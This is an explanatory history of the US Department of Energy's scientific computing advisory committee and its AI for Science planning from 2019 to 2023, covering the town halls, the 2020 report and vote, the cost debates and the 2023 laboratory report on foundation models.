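# The US Department of Energy's scientific computing advisers and its AI for science programme

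## The advisory committee and the 2019 town halls

The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC) was a panel of outside experts that advised the US Department of Energy (DOE) on supercomputing and, from 2019, on artificial intelligence. DOE owns 17 national laboratories, some of which run the country's largest research computers. In 2019 three of the laboratories began planning a research programme in what they called AI for Science. Laboratory staff and the department revised and expanded the plan over the next five years, and in late 2025 the federal government assigned DOE a similar national programme, the Genesis Mission.

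Most of the planning documents came from staff at the laboratories that would do much of the work. ASCAC's formal advice consists only of the reports its members voted to accept. The committee also heard briefings on the laboratories' plans, but these did not commit it to anything.

### How the committee worked

DOE's Office of Science funds basic research and runs most of the department's large scientific facilities, such as particle accelerators and X-ray sources. Its Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) programme pays for supercomputers, a research network, mathematics and computer science. DOE set up the programme's advisory committee, ASCAC, on 12 August 1999, according to the department's *About ASCAC*, and drew its members mainly from universities, industry and the national laboratories. DOE's page on its science committees, *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, says that laboratory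 staff are included because federal law requires the membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view.

An under secretary of energy appointed the members and the chair. The Department of Energy's *ASCAC Charter* of 2009 provided for about 20 members, and its *Advisory Committee Charter* of June 2023 for about 30. Members served without pay and met roughly three times a year. They mostly did not choose their subjects, because both charters tie the committee's advice to "charges", formal letters from the director of the Office of Science asking it to answer set questions. The charters also list some standing topics, such as periodic reviews of ASCR.

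One charge from these years, on the Exascale Computing Initiative, shows the whole procedure. The initiative was DOE's programme to build computers that perform a billion billion operations a second, together with the software for them. Its research arm was due to finish in 2023, and in a letter of 6 September 2018 the Department of Energy (2018) asked ASCAC's chair, Daniel Reed of the University of Utah, what should follow. A subcommittee under Roscoe Giles of Boston University met weekly, brought preliminary findings to the full committee a year later and returned with a revised draft in April 2020. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2020) record that one member, Martin Berzins, still wanted changes to the section on mathematics, that another agreed to work them out with him, and that the committee then accepted the draft unanimously. The full committee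 had to vote because, under the charter, a subcommittee cannot report to DOE directly or decide anything on the parent committee's behalf.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs ASCAC. Its current text, the U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), bars a committee from meeting until it has filed a charter. Meetings must be open to the public and announced in advance in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A federal employee must approve the agenda beforehand and attend, and may adjourn the meeting in the public interest. The committee must keep detailed minutes, certified by its chair. A committee created by an agency lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee* (2019) announced ASCAC's renewal from 28 June 2019, a little over three weeks before the first of the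 AI meetings.

In *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001), the General Services Administration, which oversees such committees, concluded that the Act, including its openness rules, does not apply to a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee. The public could therefore watch ASCAC discuss a report and vote on it, but had no right to sit in while a subcommittee wrote it.

An accepted report still bound nobody. The Act reserves decisions on policy and action to the president and federal officers, and DOE's own description of its science committees leaves every programme decision to federal officials. The department also picked the members, set most of the questions and approved the agendas. That is a good deal of control over a body whose value lay in its independence, although the law does expect the advice itself to reflect the members' own judgment. (DOE has since replaced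 ASCAC with a single committee for the whole Office of Science.)

### From exascale to AI

The exascale programme had grown out of an earlier round of open meetings. In the spring of 2007, three laboratories, Lawrence Berkeley in California, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois, each held a two-day "town hall" on what scientists could do with exascale computers. The co-chairs, Simon, Zacharia and Stevens (2007), reported the results in *Modeling and Simulation at the Exascale for Energy and the Environment* and briefed ASCAC that August. A later set of Department of Energy laboratory slides, *A DOE Laboratory plan for providing exascale*, dates the start of American exascale planning to those meetings. ASCAC later produced several exascale studies, including a 2015 review of the initiative's conceptual design.

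*AI for Science Town Halls* (Nichols, Stevens and Yelick, 2019), the organisers' slides for ASCAC, opens with this history: the 2007 town halls, then more than ten workshops, "ASCAC engagement", a national computing strategy and finally the Exascale Computing Initiative. The organisers were now collecting ideas for "the next big thing". Exascale's funding made it an attractive model. Jeff Nichols of Oak Ridge told the committee that the initiative had received roughly $4.5 billion to $4.7 billion. The president's budget request for 2020 included $500 million for exascale computing in the Office of Science, compared with $71 million for AI and machine learning. Some ASCAC members doubted that exascale was a good model for AI.

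Nichols, Rick Stevens of Argonne and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley chaired the new series. Stevens had also been a co-chair in 2007. The laboratories organised the meetings, but DOE was closely involved. The agenda of the last one, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence for Science Town Hall Meeting* (2019), lists ASCR as sponsor, and ASCR's head, Barbara Helland, opened and closed the meeting.

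| Town hall | Dates in 2019 | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Argonne | 22–23 July | 357 |
| Oak Ridge | 20–21 August | 330 |
| Berkeley | 11–12 September | 349, plus about 100 online |
| Washington, DC | 22–23 October | 273 |

Each meeting lasted about a day and a half. Participants spent one half-day in groups by scientific field and another in groups on shared technical problems such as software, data and hardware. For each proposed breakthrough, the organisers asked what the problem was, why it mattered, what kind of AI it needed, how much data and computing it would take, and whether it was a goal for three, five or ten years. For example, a cosmology group at Berkeley proposed reconstructing the history of the visible universe from all existing survey data. The group estimated that this would take ten years and about a hundred of the largest simulations an exascale machine could run.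 Participants at the Washington meeting then reviewed summaries that writing teams had drawn from the first three meetings.

The town hall report gives attendance as more than 1,000 scientists and engineers, while ASCAC's 2020 report gives over 1,300. The larger figure probably comes from adding up registrations. *AI for Science*, an April 2020 slide deck by Stevens, Taylor and colleagues, gives a total of 1,309 calculated that way, excluding the online audience at Berkeley. This method counts anyone who registered for two meetings twice, so the two figures need not conflict. The slides also list all 17 laboratories, 39 companies and more than 90 universities among the participants.

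### What the town hall report proposed

The report, *AI for Science* by Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, appeared in 2020. It defines its subject broadly, as using machine learning and related methods to build models from data, and using those models in research, alone or with simulation. Nine of its 16 chapters cover applications: chemistry and materials, earth science, biology, high-energy physics, nuclear physics, fusion, manufacturing, energy infrastructure, and computer science. The other seven cover what AI would need to be useful in those fields, including mathematical foundations, software, data, hardware, imaging, computing at the instrument, and links between facilities.

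Looking ten years ahead, the organisers expected trained models to begin to replace some data, simulations and experiments. The main tool for this is the surrogate model. Researchers run a slow physics simulation many times, train a neural network on its inputs and outputs, then query the network instead. Its answers are approximate but can arrive orders of magnitude sooner, so researchers can search through sets of designs too large to simulate one by one. The organisers expected simulation and AI then to merge, with learned components performing some of the calculations inside conventional codes.

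Laboratories would also become partly autonomous. In a "self-driving" laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, a model interprets the measurements, and the result determines the next experiment. The materials chapter suggests that machine learning could cut the time needed to find a new class of battery material from 14 years to less than five. It also says that such a laboratory would still need expert scientists involved in the experimental loop, which is more cautious than some of the report's other passages about removing people from that loop.

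### A worked example: predicting disruptions in a fusion reactor

The fusion chapter has the fullest account of how measurements lead to a decision. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Tokamaks have held plasmas at more than 150 million degrees Celsius for many seconds. Sometimes an instability grows and the plasma abruptly escapes confinement, which physicists call a disruption. A power plant could tolerate very few disruptions.

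The data come from instruments around the machine, which record many signals during each run. A neural network from the 1990s used signals based on the assumption that the plasma is symmetrical around the ring. A system that Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang published in 2019 also used profiles, which measure how a quantity such as temperature varies from the centre of the plasma to its edge.

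Records of past runs show which ended in a disruption and when. Researchers can turn these records into training examples by choosing a look-ahead window and labelling each instant by whether a disruption followed within that window. The model learns to tell the two kinds of instant apart. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues combined a convolutional network, which is suited to picking out the shape of a profile, with a recurrent network, which follows changes over time.

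During a new run, the trained model estimates the risk from live measurements. Engineers installed one such predictor in the control system of DIII-D, a tokamak operated by General Atomics in San Diego. In the example that Stevens and colleagues reproduce, it gave several hundred milliseconds of warning. That is too short for a human operator to assess the situation, so the decision has to be automatic. If the risk crosses a set threshold, the controller can try to steer the plasma back to a stable state or bring the run to an orderly end. The designers of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, plan a forecasting system that would also predict faults in the plant around the plasma.

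If the alarm threshold is too low, false alarms end good experiments, and if it is too high, the warning comes late or not at all. Setting it well requires knowing how far to trust the model's output, and the chapter acknowledges that fusion researchers had given "very little attention" to measuring that uncertainty. This is harder for ITER because its plasma should be largely self-heating, a regime in which the chapter predicts new phenomena. A predictor trained on today's machines would have to extrapolate to ITER, where a mistake would do the most damage. The chapter identifies building known physics into the models as the approach with the highest potential benefit. It also calls for a shared data platform for fusion, because laboratories did not usually archive experimental or simulation data in a form that machine learning could use.

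### The gaps the report named

Other fields have much the same problems. Scientific instruments produce enormous amounts of data, but little of it has the labels needed for supervised training. In manufacturing, the most useful data often belongs to companies that will not share it. For such data, the report favours federated learning, in which each company trains a model on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server.

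Most methods of the time also ignored physical law. A network can fit its training data closely and still predict something that violates the conservation of energy. The chapter on foundations lists several remedies, including penalising such violations during training, designing networks that respect known symmetries, and filling gaps in the data with simulation. It adds that researchers had tried many of these only in particular areas and lacked the mathematics to choose among them.

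Uncertainty was a problem in many fields besides fusion. Changes to an input that are too small to see can flip a classifier's answer, and the established statistical methods for putting error bars on a neural network's predictions took too much computing for many problems. The authors also worried that a model may give the right answer because of a coincidence in its training data. They argued that one dataset usually cannot reveal this, and that a person or an AI system has to form a rival hypothesis and design an experiment to test it.

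These chapters have aged better than the forecasts of outcomes, some of which read like advertising ("build life to spec"). The report says that it is not a detailed implementation plan, and its conclusions offer only two broad suggestions for work with industry, one on common tools for instruments and one on computing infrastructure.

### What ASCAC heard

Nichols briefed the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC) on 23 September 2019, after three of the four town halls. According to the committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2019), David Levermore said that DOE was behind industry, other countries and most universities in AI. Thom Dunning wanted pilot projects, and was less worried about falling behind than about doing the work well. Tony Hey thought the laboratories had a particular opportunity because they had both leading supercomputers and enormous amounts of scientific data.

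Valerie Taylor of Argonne presented the finished report on 24 April 2020, shortly after the committee voted on the exascale draft. Richard Lethin asked how DOE planned to implement it, and Helland said the first step would be a planned computing and data infrastructure connecting AI to the experimental facilities. The minutes of the two briefings record questions and comments but no vote on the town hall report. By then ASCAC's own subcommittee on AI, led by Hey, was at work.

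## The committee's own 2020 report and vote

Hey's subcommittee was formed because DOE had asked ASCAC for its own view of AI. DOE's agenda for the committee's January 2020 meeting lists a report on the town halls, followed by a new charge on coordinating AI across the Office of Science. The full committee accepted the subcommittee's report eight months later.

### The charge and the evidence

The charge letter asked ASCAC to assess the opportunities and challenges that AI and machine learning presented for science, technology and the office's missions. It also asked ASCAC to identify strategies that ASCR could use in response, together with the other Office of Science programmes. The letter warned that the technical side might prove harder than people then expected. It did not ask whether DOE should run a large AI programme at all, or what the same money might achieve elsewhere. *ASCAC Subcommittee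 on AI/ML*, Hey's slides introducing the task, gave deadlines of May 2020 for preliminary comments and August for a final report.

The final draft, ASCAC's *Subcommittee on AI/ML, Data-intensive Science and High-Performance Computing* (2020), lists 14 members. Only Hey, chief data scientist at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain, and Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee sat on ASCAC. Six more came from universities, and one came from the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, which DOE had set up in September 2019 to coordinate its AI work. The other five represented the Office of Science's other advisory committees, as the charge required. Those committees covered materials and chemistry, biology and the environment, fusion, high-energy physics, and nuclear physics. Hey had proposed candidates from Microsoft, Amazon and the drug company GSK, but none is on the final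 list.

At its first meeting, in February 2020, the subcommittee heard from the town hall organisers and speakers from Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Officials from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) described their agencies' AI programmes. At later meetings, held on Zoom, the five advisory committee representatives reported on their fields, GSK and General Electric described industrial uses of AI, and the chip makers Cerebras and Intel presented hardware.

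The laboratories alone could not have supplied such a broad range of witnesses, but the report still relies heavily on the town halls. ASCAC relied on those meetings for AI's likely effect on science, which it said they had "carefully evaluated", and took several of its "grand challenges" directly from the laboratories' report. In the chapter on applications, ASCAC lists the five fields' research priorities in turn and admits that nobody had separated the needs they share from those specific to one field. The report is therefore a fairly weak independent check on the laboratories' ambitions, though it is more useful on what existing AI could not do.

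### The findings, and the case against relying on commercial AI

Most of the eight findings support a programme. The subcommittee called the convergence of AI, large datasets and supercomputing a "once in a generation" opportunity, and expected AI to help scientists cope with the data from DOE's upgraded facilities. It found that this would take sensors, networks and software as well as computing power. It thought the laboratories were well placed to do the work because their scientists, mathematicians and computer engineers had learned to design systems together during the exascale project. It also found that industry would benefit, that DOE would need a trained workforce, and that DOE should work with other agencies and countries.

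The remaining finding was that commercial tools and existing algorithms would not meet scientific needs. It matters most because otherwise DOE could have bought most of what it wanted. ASCAC gave four reasons, which overlap with the gaps named in the town hall report. Scientific datasets are often small and seldom labelled. New data can be very expensive because collecting them may take time at a major facility. General-purpose tools don't account for physical laws. And when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, scientists need guarantees about when a method applies and how large its errors may be.

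According to the report, many algorithms were also "brittle", failing on problems unlike those they were designed for, and researchers could not reliably tell how far to trust a model beyond its training data. Developers of autonomous vehicles had made progress on analysing data in real time, but some particle physics experiments need a decision in less than a microsecond. Detecting anomalies was also difficult, because an event can be statistically unusual without being physically interesting.

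Software had similar gaps. The subcommittee estimated that the deep learning code getting worldwide attention made up less than 10% of what scientists would need. Popular data management systems such as Hadoop and Spark handled large, static collections, while AI training needed a flexible stream of many small data points. But Horovod, a framework from Uber for training one model across many processors, had already run at the full scale of DOE's machines.

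The argument is strongest on error guarantees and speed, where technology companies had little reason to meet the standards of a physics experiment. It is weaker on small datasets, because ASCAC wanted research on self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on data without human labels, and technology companies went on to build their general-purpose models largely that way. By 2026, the DOE Office of Science was instead asking ASCAC's successor, in *Charges to the Office of Science Advisory Committee*, how the office could build on American companies' open models while still meeting scientific needs.

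### Six recommendations

The subcommittee recommended that the Office of Science:

1. start a ten-year AI for Science initiative, running from basic research to tools in routine use at DOE facilities;
2. organise it around applications, algorithms, software and hardware, with funding on the exascale scale;
3. build an "instrument-to-edge" system that connects scientific instruments to the computing they need;
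4. train and retain an AI workforce;
5. collaborate with other federal agencies, especially NSF and NIH;
6. collaborate with "like-minded" countries, above all on software.

The workforce proposals are the most concrete. Most computing students were learning tools for commercial work, and few outside the sciences learned numerical methods or older scientific languages such as Fortran. ASCAC wanted a new graduate fellowship modelled on DOE's existing one in computational science, more summer schools, and open datasets from DOE research for teaching. It also suggested one or more joint research institutes with NSF. DOE already had a cancer computing project with part of NIH.

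The international recommendation fits poorly with the rest of the report. The report argues that the United States must lead in AI to keep leading in innovation, and also that rebuilding the world's scientific software is too large a job for any one country. Both could be true, but the report does not say which parts of the work DOE should share with other countries.

The subcommittee also endorsed an earlier call for ASCR to reinvest in applied mathematics and computer science. It said that using AI in practice was still "predominantly an art".

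### How the ten-year initiative would work

Three of the four themes came from DOE's exascale work. DOE had developed applications, software and machines together, a practice called co-design, so that scientific needs shaped the computer. The subcommittee added the fourth theme, algorithms and foundations, because nobody had an adequate theory of how deep neural networks reach their answers, and scientists would hesitate to base important decisions on the networks without such a theory.

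A particle detector shows why the themes depend on one another. If the experiment needs a decision in under a microsecond, only some algorithms will be fast enough. The chip beside the detector may also have to run on very little power and withstand radiation or extreme cold. The software has to link that chip to the instrument and to the much larger computer where researchers trained the model. Teams that solve these problems separately could easily produce parts that do not fit together.

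The initiative would begin with an "incubation" phase of coordinated research projects, with co-design centres connecting the four themes. The purpose of this phase was to choose the scientific grand challenges and specify the tools each would require. More focused phases of development and deployment would follow, and research would continue alongside them because the subcommittee expected the later work to raise new questions.

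ASCAC described success as "pervasive exploitation" of AI in all areas of DOE science after five to ten years. That is hard to measure, and the AI initiative had no equivalent of exascale's definite target for computing speed.

### Processing data at the instrument

Users of DOE's facilities could take months to analyse the data from a few shifts of experiments, and planned upgrades would add to the backlog. The instrument-to-edge proposal was meant to reduce this backlog. "Edge" computing means processing data close to the sensor that produces them, instead of first sending everything to a distant computing centre.

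In the proposed system, computers at the facility would use AI models to pick out events and anomalies in the incoming data and reduce it to a manageable rate. A fast link would connect them to DOE's supercomputers, where simulation and AI could help researchers interpret the results and steer the experiment. The facilities would share a common set of software, which could be specialised for particular instruments. ASCR would lead the work with Basic Energy Sciences, the Office of Science programme responsible for the large X-ray and neutron sources. Privacy, security and the licensing of commercial data are serious obstacles, according to the report.

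When the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee discussed the report, Vint Cerf, a committee member and co-designer of the internet's basic protocols, worried that such a system could filter out new discoveries. Hey's reply, as recorded in the committee's minutes for September 2020, did not address this concern. He said that AI had many uses in controlling complex equipment, and that the proposal was an innovative way for ASCR to fund joint projects.

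The report contains a better reply. Some experiments produce more data than anyone can store even temporarily, so some of it must be discarded. Many instruments already use triggers, which are rules programmed in advance to select which events to record. A fixed rule will miss events its designers did not anticipate, and the subcommittee hoped that models able to learn would catch rare events that existing methods lose.

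That hope depends on how researchers train the models. Cerf had also asked whether machine learning could make discoveries without labelled data. Hey said that a graduate student might label part of a dataset, or researchers might train on simulated data, but that wholly unsupervised learning was still unexplored. A filter trained on simulations is based only on the physics included in them, which makes Cerf's concern more serious. Researchers could check what the filter had discarded by keeping a random sample of unfiltered data, but the report does not propose this.

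### What it would cost

The subcommittee asked for funding on the same scale as the Exascale Computing Initiative and its research arm, the Exascale Computing Project, but gave no dollar figure. Nichols estimated the initiative's cost at $4.5 billion to $4.7 billion, or $450 million to $470 million a year if spread evenly over ten years. That annual amount is more than six times the president's $71 million request for Office of Science AI in fiscal 2020.

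DOE's initiative would have roughly matched NSF's total AI spending, which NSF told the subcommittee was over $450 million in fiscal 2019. ASCR's entire budget for fiscal 2020 was $980 million, although the initiative would have involved all six Office of Science research programmes.

These comparisons are rough. Nichols' figure covers the exascale machines as well as the research, so an initiative modelled only on the Exascale Computing Project would have cost less. Spending would probably also have started low, during the incubation phase, and risen later. ASCAC did not divide the cost among the four themes or consider what a smaller programme could achieve. The largest request in its advice was therefore based on an analogy with exascale. Some committee members had been questioning that analogy for a year.

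### The argument over the exascale model

At the September 2019 briefing, David Levermore objected that exascale had centred on DOE, whereas AI was broadly distributed and DOE's researchers were still learning it. He suggested that they stay within their existing programme lines and use the new technology. According to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's minutes, Nichols answered that the right comparison was with the broad Exascale Computing Initiative, not the project inside it. This hardly answered the objection, since DOE had led both.

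Levermore returned to the subject in April 2020, saying that a huge community outside DOE, including the pharmaceutical industry, was exploring ideas relevant to the department. Valerie Taylor replied that the laboratories were already collaborating with universities. Hey added that the companies' presentations had shown how differently industry approached AI, and repeated his point that DOE's large datasets set it apart. Hey gave much the same answer later that day when Martin Berzins asked where DOE's emphasis should lie, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's minutes.

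Hey had a good argument for DOE applying AI to its own data. It was a less convincing argument for spending as much as exascale had cost, because an agency can have unique data and still rely mainly on methods that other people develop. The case for that spending therefore also depended on the finding about commercial tools, which only partly supported it.

Thom Dunning objected to the timing. He had called for pilot projects in 2019, and Nichols had replied that some were already under way and that DOE needed to move quickly. When the finished report came before the committee in September 2020, Dunning observed that the AI project was less well defined than exascale had been. Hey agreed, and said that part of the research programme's purpose was to work out which services scientists would need.

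Dunning also expected a communication gap, because the exascale project had employed people with a deep understanding of computing, while AI for Science would bring in many who knew much less about it. He recommended that DOE fund a few multidisciplinary projects specifically to understand these problems before it began a large programme. Hey said that subcommittee members were interested in something like SciDAC, a long-running DOE scheme that pairs scientists in other fields with computing specialists. Doug Kothe, who directed the exascale project, suggested that the incubation phase might meet Dunning's concern.

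It might have done, but Dunning wanted to learn from small projects before deciding on a large one, whereas the incubation phase would have come after DOE had committed to a ten-year initiative. The report sets no test that the early projects had to pass before the larger spending began.

### The vote of 24 September 2020

After this discussion the chair, Daniel Reed, asked whether anyone had reservations about approving the report. Cerf moved to accept it, Sandy Landsberg seconded, and the committee accepted it unanimously by voice vote. Levermore attended the meeting, but the committee's minutes record no comment from him in the discussion of the report.

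This vote came with no recorded request for changes, unlike the April vote on the exascale draft. It made the ten-year initiative, including the funding request, ASCAC's formal advice to DOE. Dunning and Cerf may still have had doubts, since members can accept a report as sound overall while doubting parts of it. The published version, DOE Office of Science's *Opportunities and Challenges from Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, takes its title from the charge.

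Chris Fall, the director of the Office of Science, spoke directly after the vote and called AI for Science "revolutionary". He also said that DOE and NSF approve the stages of a project in different ways, which is an obstacle to large joint projects. Barbara Helland, ASCR's head, then told the committee that new initiatives planned for fiscal 2021 would have to wait for a budget.

### Parallel advice from the energy secretary's board

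Another group of outside advisers was examining DOE's AI work at the same time. In October 2019 the energy secretary, Rick Perry, asked the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB) how DOE could best apply AI across its energy, science and national security missions. Samantha Ravich of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and Thomas Rosenbaum, president of the California Institute of Technology, led the working group. The group consulted DOE's leaders and four of its 17 laboratories, published preliminary findings in March 2020 and sent its final recommendations to the board in August.

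The group was mostly concerned with management. It found that DOE had no system for sharing data, models and lessons learned, so every AI project had to "start anew". It thought cybersecurity got too little attention in projects, and that staff who wanted to specialise in AI had no clear career path. DOE's AI office had in fact built a database of more than 300 AI projects, but its first survey left out the work at the national laboratories.

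The proposed remedy was a permanent "DOE-wide AI Capability" covering the weapons and applied energy laboratories as well as the Office of Science's. It would track AI projects, advise on tools, run a central data repository, review data for sensitive material and spread good security practice. SEAB's group also wanted a formal AI workforce strategy and binding rules on which data to collect and keep, so that individual researchers would no longer make those decisions.

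Both reports called for better data and more AI specialists, but they disagreed about how to use them. ASCAC wanted DOE to share open datasets widely with universities, while the working group's March findings rejected openness as the default until someone had considered how others might use the data. ASCAC also proposed courses to update experimental scientists' skills. The working group thought that chemists and biologists should not have to become AI experts and should be able to call on a central professional staff. Neither report gave a total cost, but the working group accepted that paying for the new organisation would mean trade-offs with DOE's existing priorities, an issue ASCAC's report does not discuss.

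## The 2023 report and the laboratories' foundation models

DOE funded a good deal of AI research after ASCAC's vote in September 2020, but it did not start the ten-year initiative the committee had recommended. In June 2023 Rick Stevens of Argonne was still asking ASCAC to support a large AI programme. Hey answered that the need was urgent and overdue, according to the committee's minutes.

The sums were also much smaller than the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC) had wanted. The Senate proposed $135 million for AI and machine learning in fiscal 2024, according to the committee's September 2023 minutes. This was almost double the president's request for Office of Science AI in fiscal 2020, but less than a third of the annual cost implied by the exascale comparison and about half of what the Senate proposed for quantum information science. ASCR had little room for a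 large new programme. The president had requested about $1.13 billion for it, 5.4% more than in 2023, but the House and Senate each proposed about $1.02 billion, which would have been a cut from 2023.

ASCR supported AI mainly through separate calls for research proposals. One in fiscal 2023 covered machine learning for complex systems. Another offered up to $27 million for software to analyse data during experiments at X-ray and neutron facilities, much as ASCAC had proposed in its instrument-to-edge recommendation. DOE was also planning an Integrated Research Infrastructure to connect its instruments, data and supercomputers. That plan began with the fiscal 2021 budget request, before ASCAC's vote, so it did not originate in the committee's report.

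### Why the laboratories met again

The laboratories held three more workshops in 2022 and published the results in 2023 in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. Laboratory staff wrote most of the report, although the US Department of Energy's name is on the cover.

They met again mainly because of the effect of scale. In 2019 it had seemed reasonable to expect large gains from research groups adopting AI on their own. Since then, companies had trained language models on far more data, and some of these models could learn a new task from a few examples, which their developers had not planned. The authors concluded that gradual adoption would now leave DOE following others. ChatGPT reached 100 million users while they were compiling the report.

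The 2023 report also acknowledged that, although DOE had led the development of scientific simulation for 50 years, industry was leading many of the main trends in AI. This concedes much of David Levermore's objection to the exascale model, but the report still proposed something like exascale, a set of campaigns in which hundreds of people from laboratories, universities and industry would build large models for particular scientific problems. It argued that companies would not do this work because their data and incentives were different.

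Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley led the 2019 meetings, and Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia joined them in 2022. These three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, and their participation added weapons work to the plan. Major weapons refurbishments run on average 3.5 years behind their original schedules. The 2023 report proposed training a model on the whole record of past and present weapons work, so that it could draft a detailed design from a new set of requirements, a budget and a deadline. Specialists would then work from the draft.

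Drafting nuclear weapon designs from old documents is probably the most demanding use of a model in the report. The United States does not carry out nuclear tests, so designers depend on simulations with well-understood error limits. The model would need checking to the same standard, which could use up some of the time it saved.

### Methods shared across fields

Most of the 2020 town hall report is organised by scientific field. The 2023 report begins with six methods that its authors thought could serve many fields: surrogate models, property prediction and inverse design, control of complex systems, autonomous discovery, AI for programming, and foundation models.

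Surrogate models, the fast approximations of simulations described in the town hall report, had become central to the plan. According to the U.S. Department of Energy report, faster computers would not be enough, because making a three-dimensional simulation ten times finer would take a computer 10,000 times more powerful. Ten times as many points in each direction means 1,000 times as many points overall, and the simulation must usually also take ten times as many time steps. By then, surrogates had achieved speedups of between 100 and more than a billion times. One that imitates a detailed fusion plasma code runs over 5,000 times faster, so a calculation that took an hour would finish in under a second.

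A surrogate with no physics built into it is quick to train but tends to fail on conditions unlike those in its training data. Researchers can instead simplify the governing equations. This approach usually gives more reliable answers in unfamiliar conditions, but it takes longer to develop and saves less computing time.

Property prediction starts with a design, such as a molecule, and estimates how it will behave. Inverse design starts with the desired properties and looks for a design that has them. A chemist might ask for a molecule that is liquid at room temperature, stores a lot of heat and is not toxic. An algorithm then proposes candidates, scores them with a fast model and uses the scores to guide its search. The search can settle on a design that looks good only because the scoring model is wrong about it. The report therefore calls for models that give reliable estimates of their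 own uncertainty, including at the edges of their training data.

The 2023 report proposed using "digital twins" for control. A digital twin is a computer model of one particular system, such as a power grid or a reactor, kept current with data from the system's sensors. Operators or control software can try an action on the twin before taking it in reality, so the twin has to run several orders of magnitude faster than the real system. The report proposed a cautious trial on the power grid, in which the AI would at first only give advice, then take part in operating decisions, and later control equipment.

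The 2023 report uses "autonomous discovery" for what the town hall report called the self-driving laboratory. Its model is ADAM, a robot that generated and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. The 2023 report justifies automation by the number of possibilities. A protein with 100 positions, each filled by one of 20 amino acids, has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Even 100,000 experiments are more than people can carry out in today's laboratories, so the report calls automation the only practical solution.

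A laboratory that worked a million times faster would still test a negligible share of the 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, so nearly all of the benefit has to come from the model's choice of experiments. Robots help mainly by supplying the results the model learns from.

The programming proposals were more immediate. AI assistants would adapt scientific codes to new chips, look for faults and help to prove that critical software was correct. The goal was to make programmers at least ten times as productive. The report predicted that commercial assistants would be of limited use because DOE's codes are unusual and there are few examples to learn from. That assessment was based on early tools such as GitHub Copilot and has dated quickly.

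### How a scientific foundation model would work

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Developers typically hide part of the data and train the model to fill it in. By filling in missing words, for example, a model learns much of a language's structure without anyone labelling the text. Developers can then adapt it to a particular job using a much smaller set of examples. This suited DOE because most of its data had no labels.

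Language models train by predicting missing words, and it is hard to find an equivalent task for scientific data. A sentence is a sequence, but a molecule has a three-dimensional structure, and a fluid simulation may assign several quantities to every point in space. For molecular design, the 2023 report acknowledged that neither the best way to represent the data nor the right training task was known. It also said that scientific models had not yet been shown to learn new tasks from a few examples, as language models had.

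Under the U.S. Department of Energy report's ambitious plan, each foundation model would become a "digital" subject matter expert, trained on a field's simulations, experiments, computer codes and published papers. It could make predictions, suggest designs and spot inconsistencies between published results. The plan was to have prototypes with millions to billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) within one to three years, the first digital experts within ten, and use across DOE within twenty.

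A fusion project at Lawrence Livermore shows the idea on a small scale. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a capsule of fuel until the fuel starts to fuse. Experiments are scarce, and the simulations that are fast enough to run in large numbers leave out some of the physics. The researchers had results from 19 experiments at the Omega laser and 30,000 of these simulations, covering designs that varied in nine ways.

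Nineteen experimental results were too few to cover the possible designs, since trying just three values for each of the nine variables would take 3⁹, or 19,683, experiments. The researchers therefore first trained a neural network on the simulations, so that it captured roughly how each variable affects the outcome. They then used the 19 experimental results to adjust the network, a technique called transfer learning. The adjusted network predicted later experiments with significantly less error than the simulations alone.

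This works because the network has to learn only the difference between the simulations and reality, which may be a much simpler pattern than the full physics. It is less likely to work for designs far from any of the 19 experiments, where the simulations could be wrong in new ways. A foundation model applies the same two steps to much broader data. It has the same weakness, and users have more difficulty telling how far a question is from what the model has learned.

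### Trust and misuse

In the report's chapters on methods, most of the discussion of safety is about reliability. The report uses "assurance" for the problem of knowing whether a system is making the right decision for the right reason. For a digital twin, this means limiting its errors, checking it repeatedly as the real system changes, and ensuring that small changes in the data do not disrupt it. Operators also need to know why the twin reached a decision and when the real system has entered a state that the twin's training did not cover.

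Attackers could also "poison" a model by inserting false data into its training set, so the 2023 report called for developers to keep records of where data came from. Developers of a shared foundation model could concentrate their efforts on making one model safe, but any remaining flaw would spread to every application built on it.

The U.S. Department of Energy report warns that foundation models for security, biomedicine and healthcare could be misused to spread harm and threaten the country. It says such models "should only be developed as a joint effort" drawing on the expertise of government agencies. The same passage proposes using AI against a pathogen engineered with AI. The report does not explain how joint development would prevent misuse, or what would stop companies from building similar models without the government. Its twenty-year goals include both "offensive" and defensive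 uses of foundation models.

Alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, was more prominent when Stevens presented the report to ASCAC. He said that aligned and trustworthy AI was imperative because AI posed risks to society and global security, and he included research on it in the programme he was promoting.

### The briefing of June 2023

In a briefing to ASCAC on 13 June 2023, Stevens described a programme called STRIDES (Secure, Trustworthy, Reliable artificial Intelligence for Discovery, Energy, and Security). It would fund research on alignment and ethics, large centres for the main scientific themes, and AI technology for the centres to share. It would also give researchers dedicated access to computers and experimental facilities. Stevens said it could be several times the size of the exascale project.

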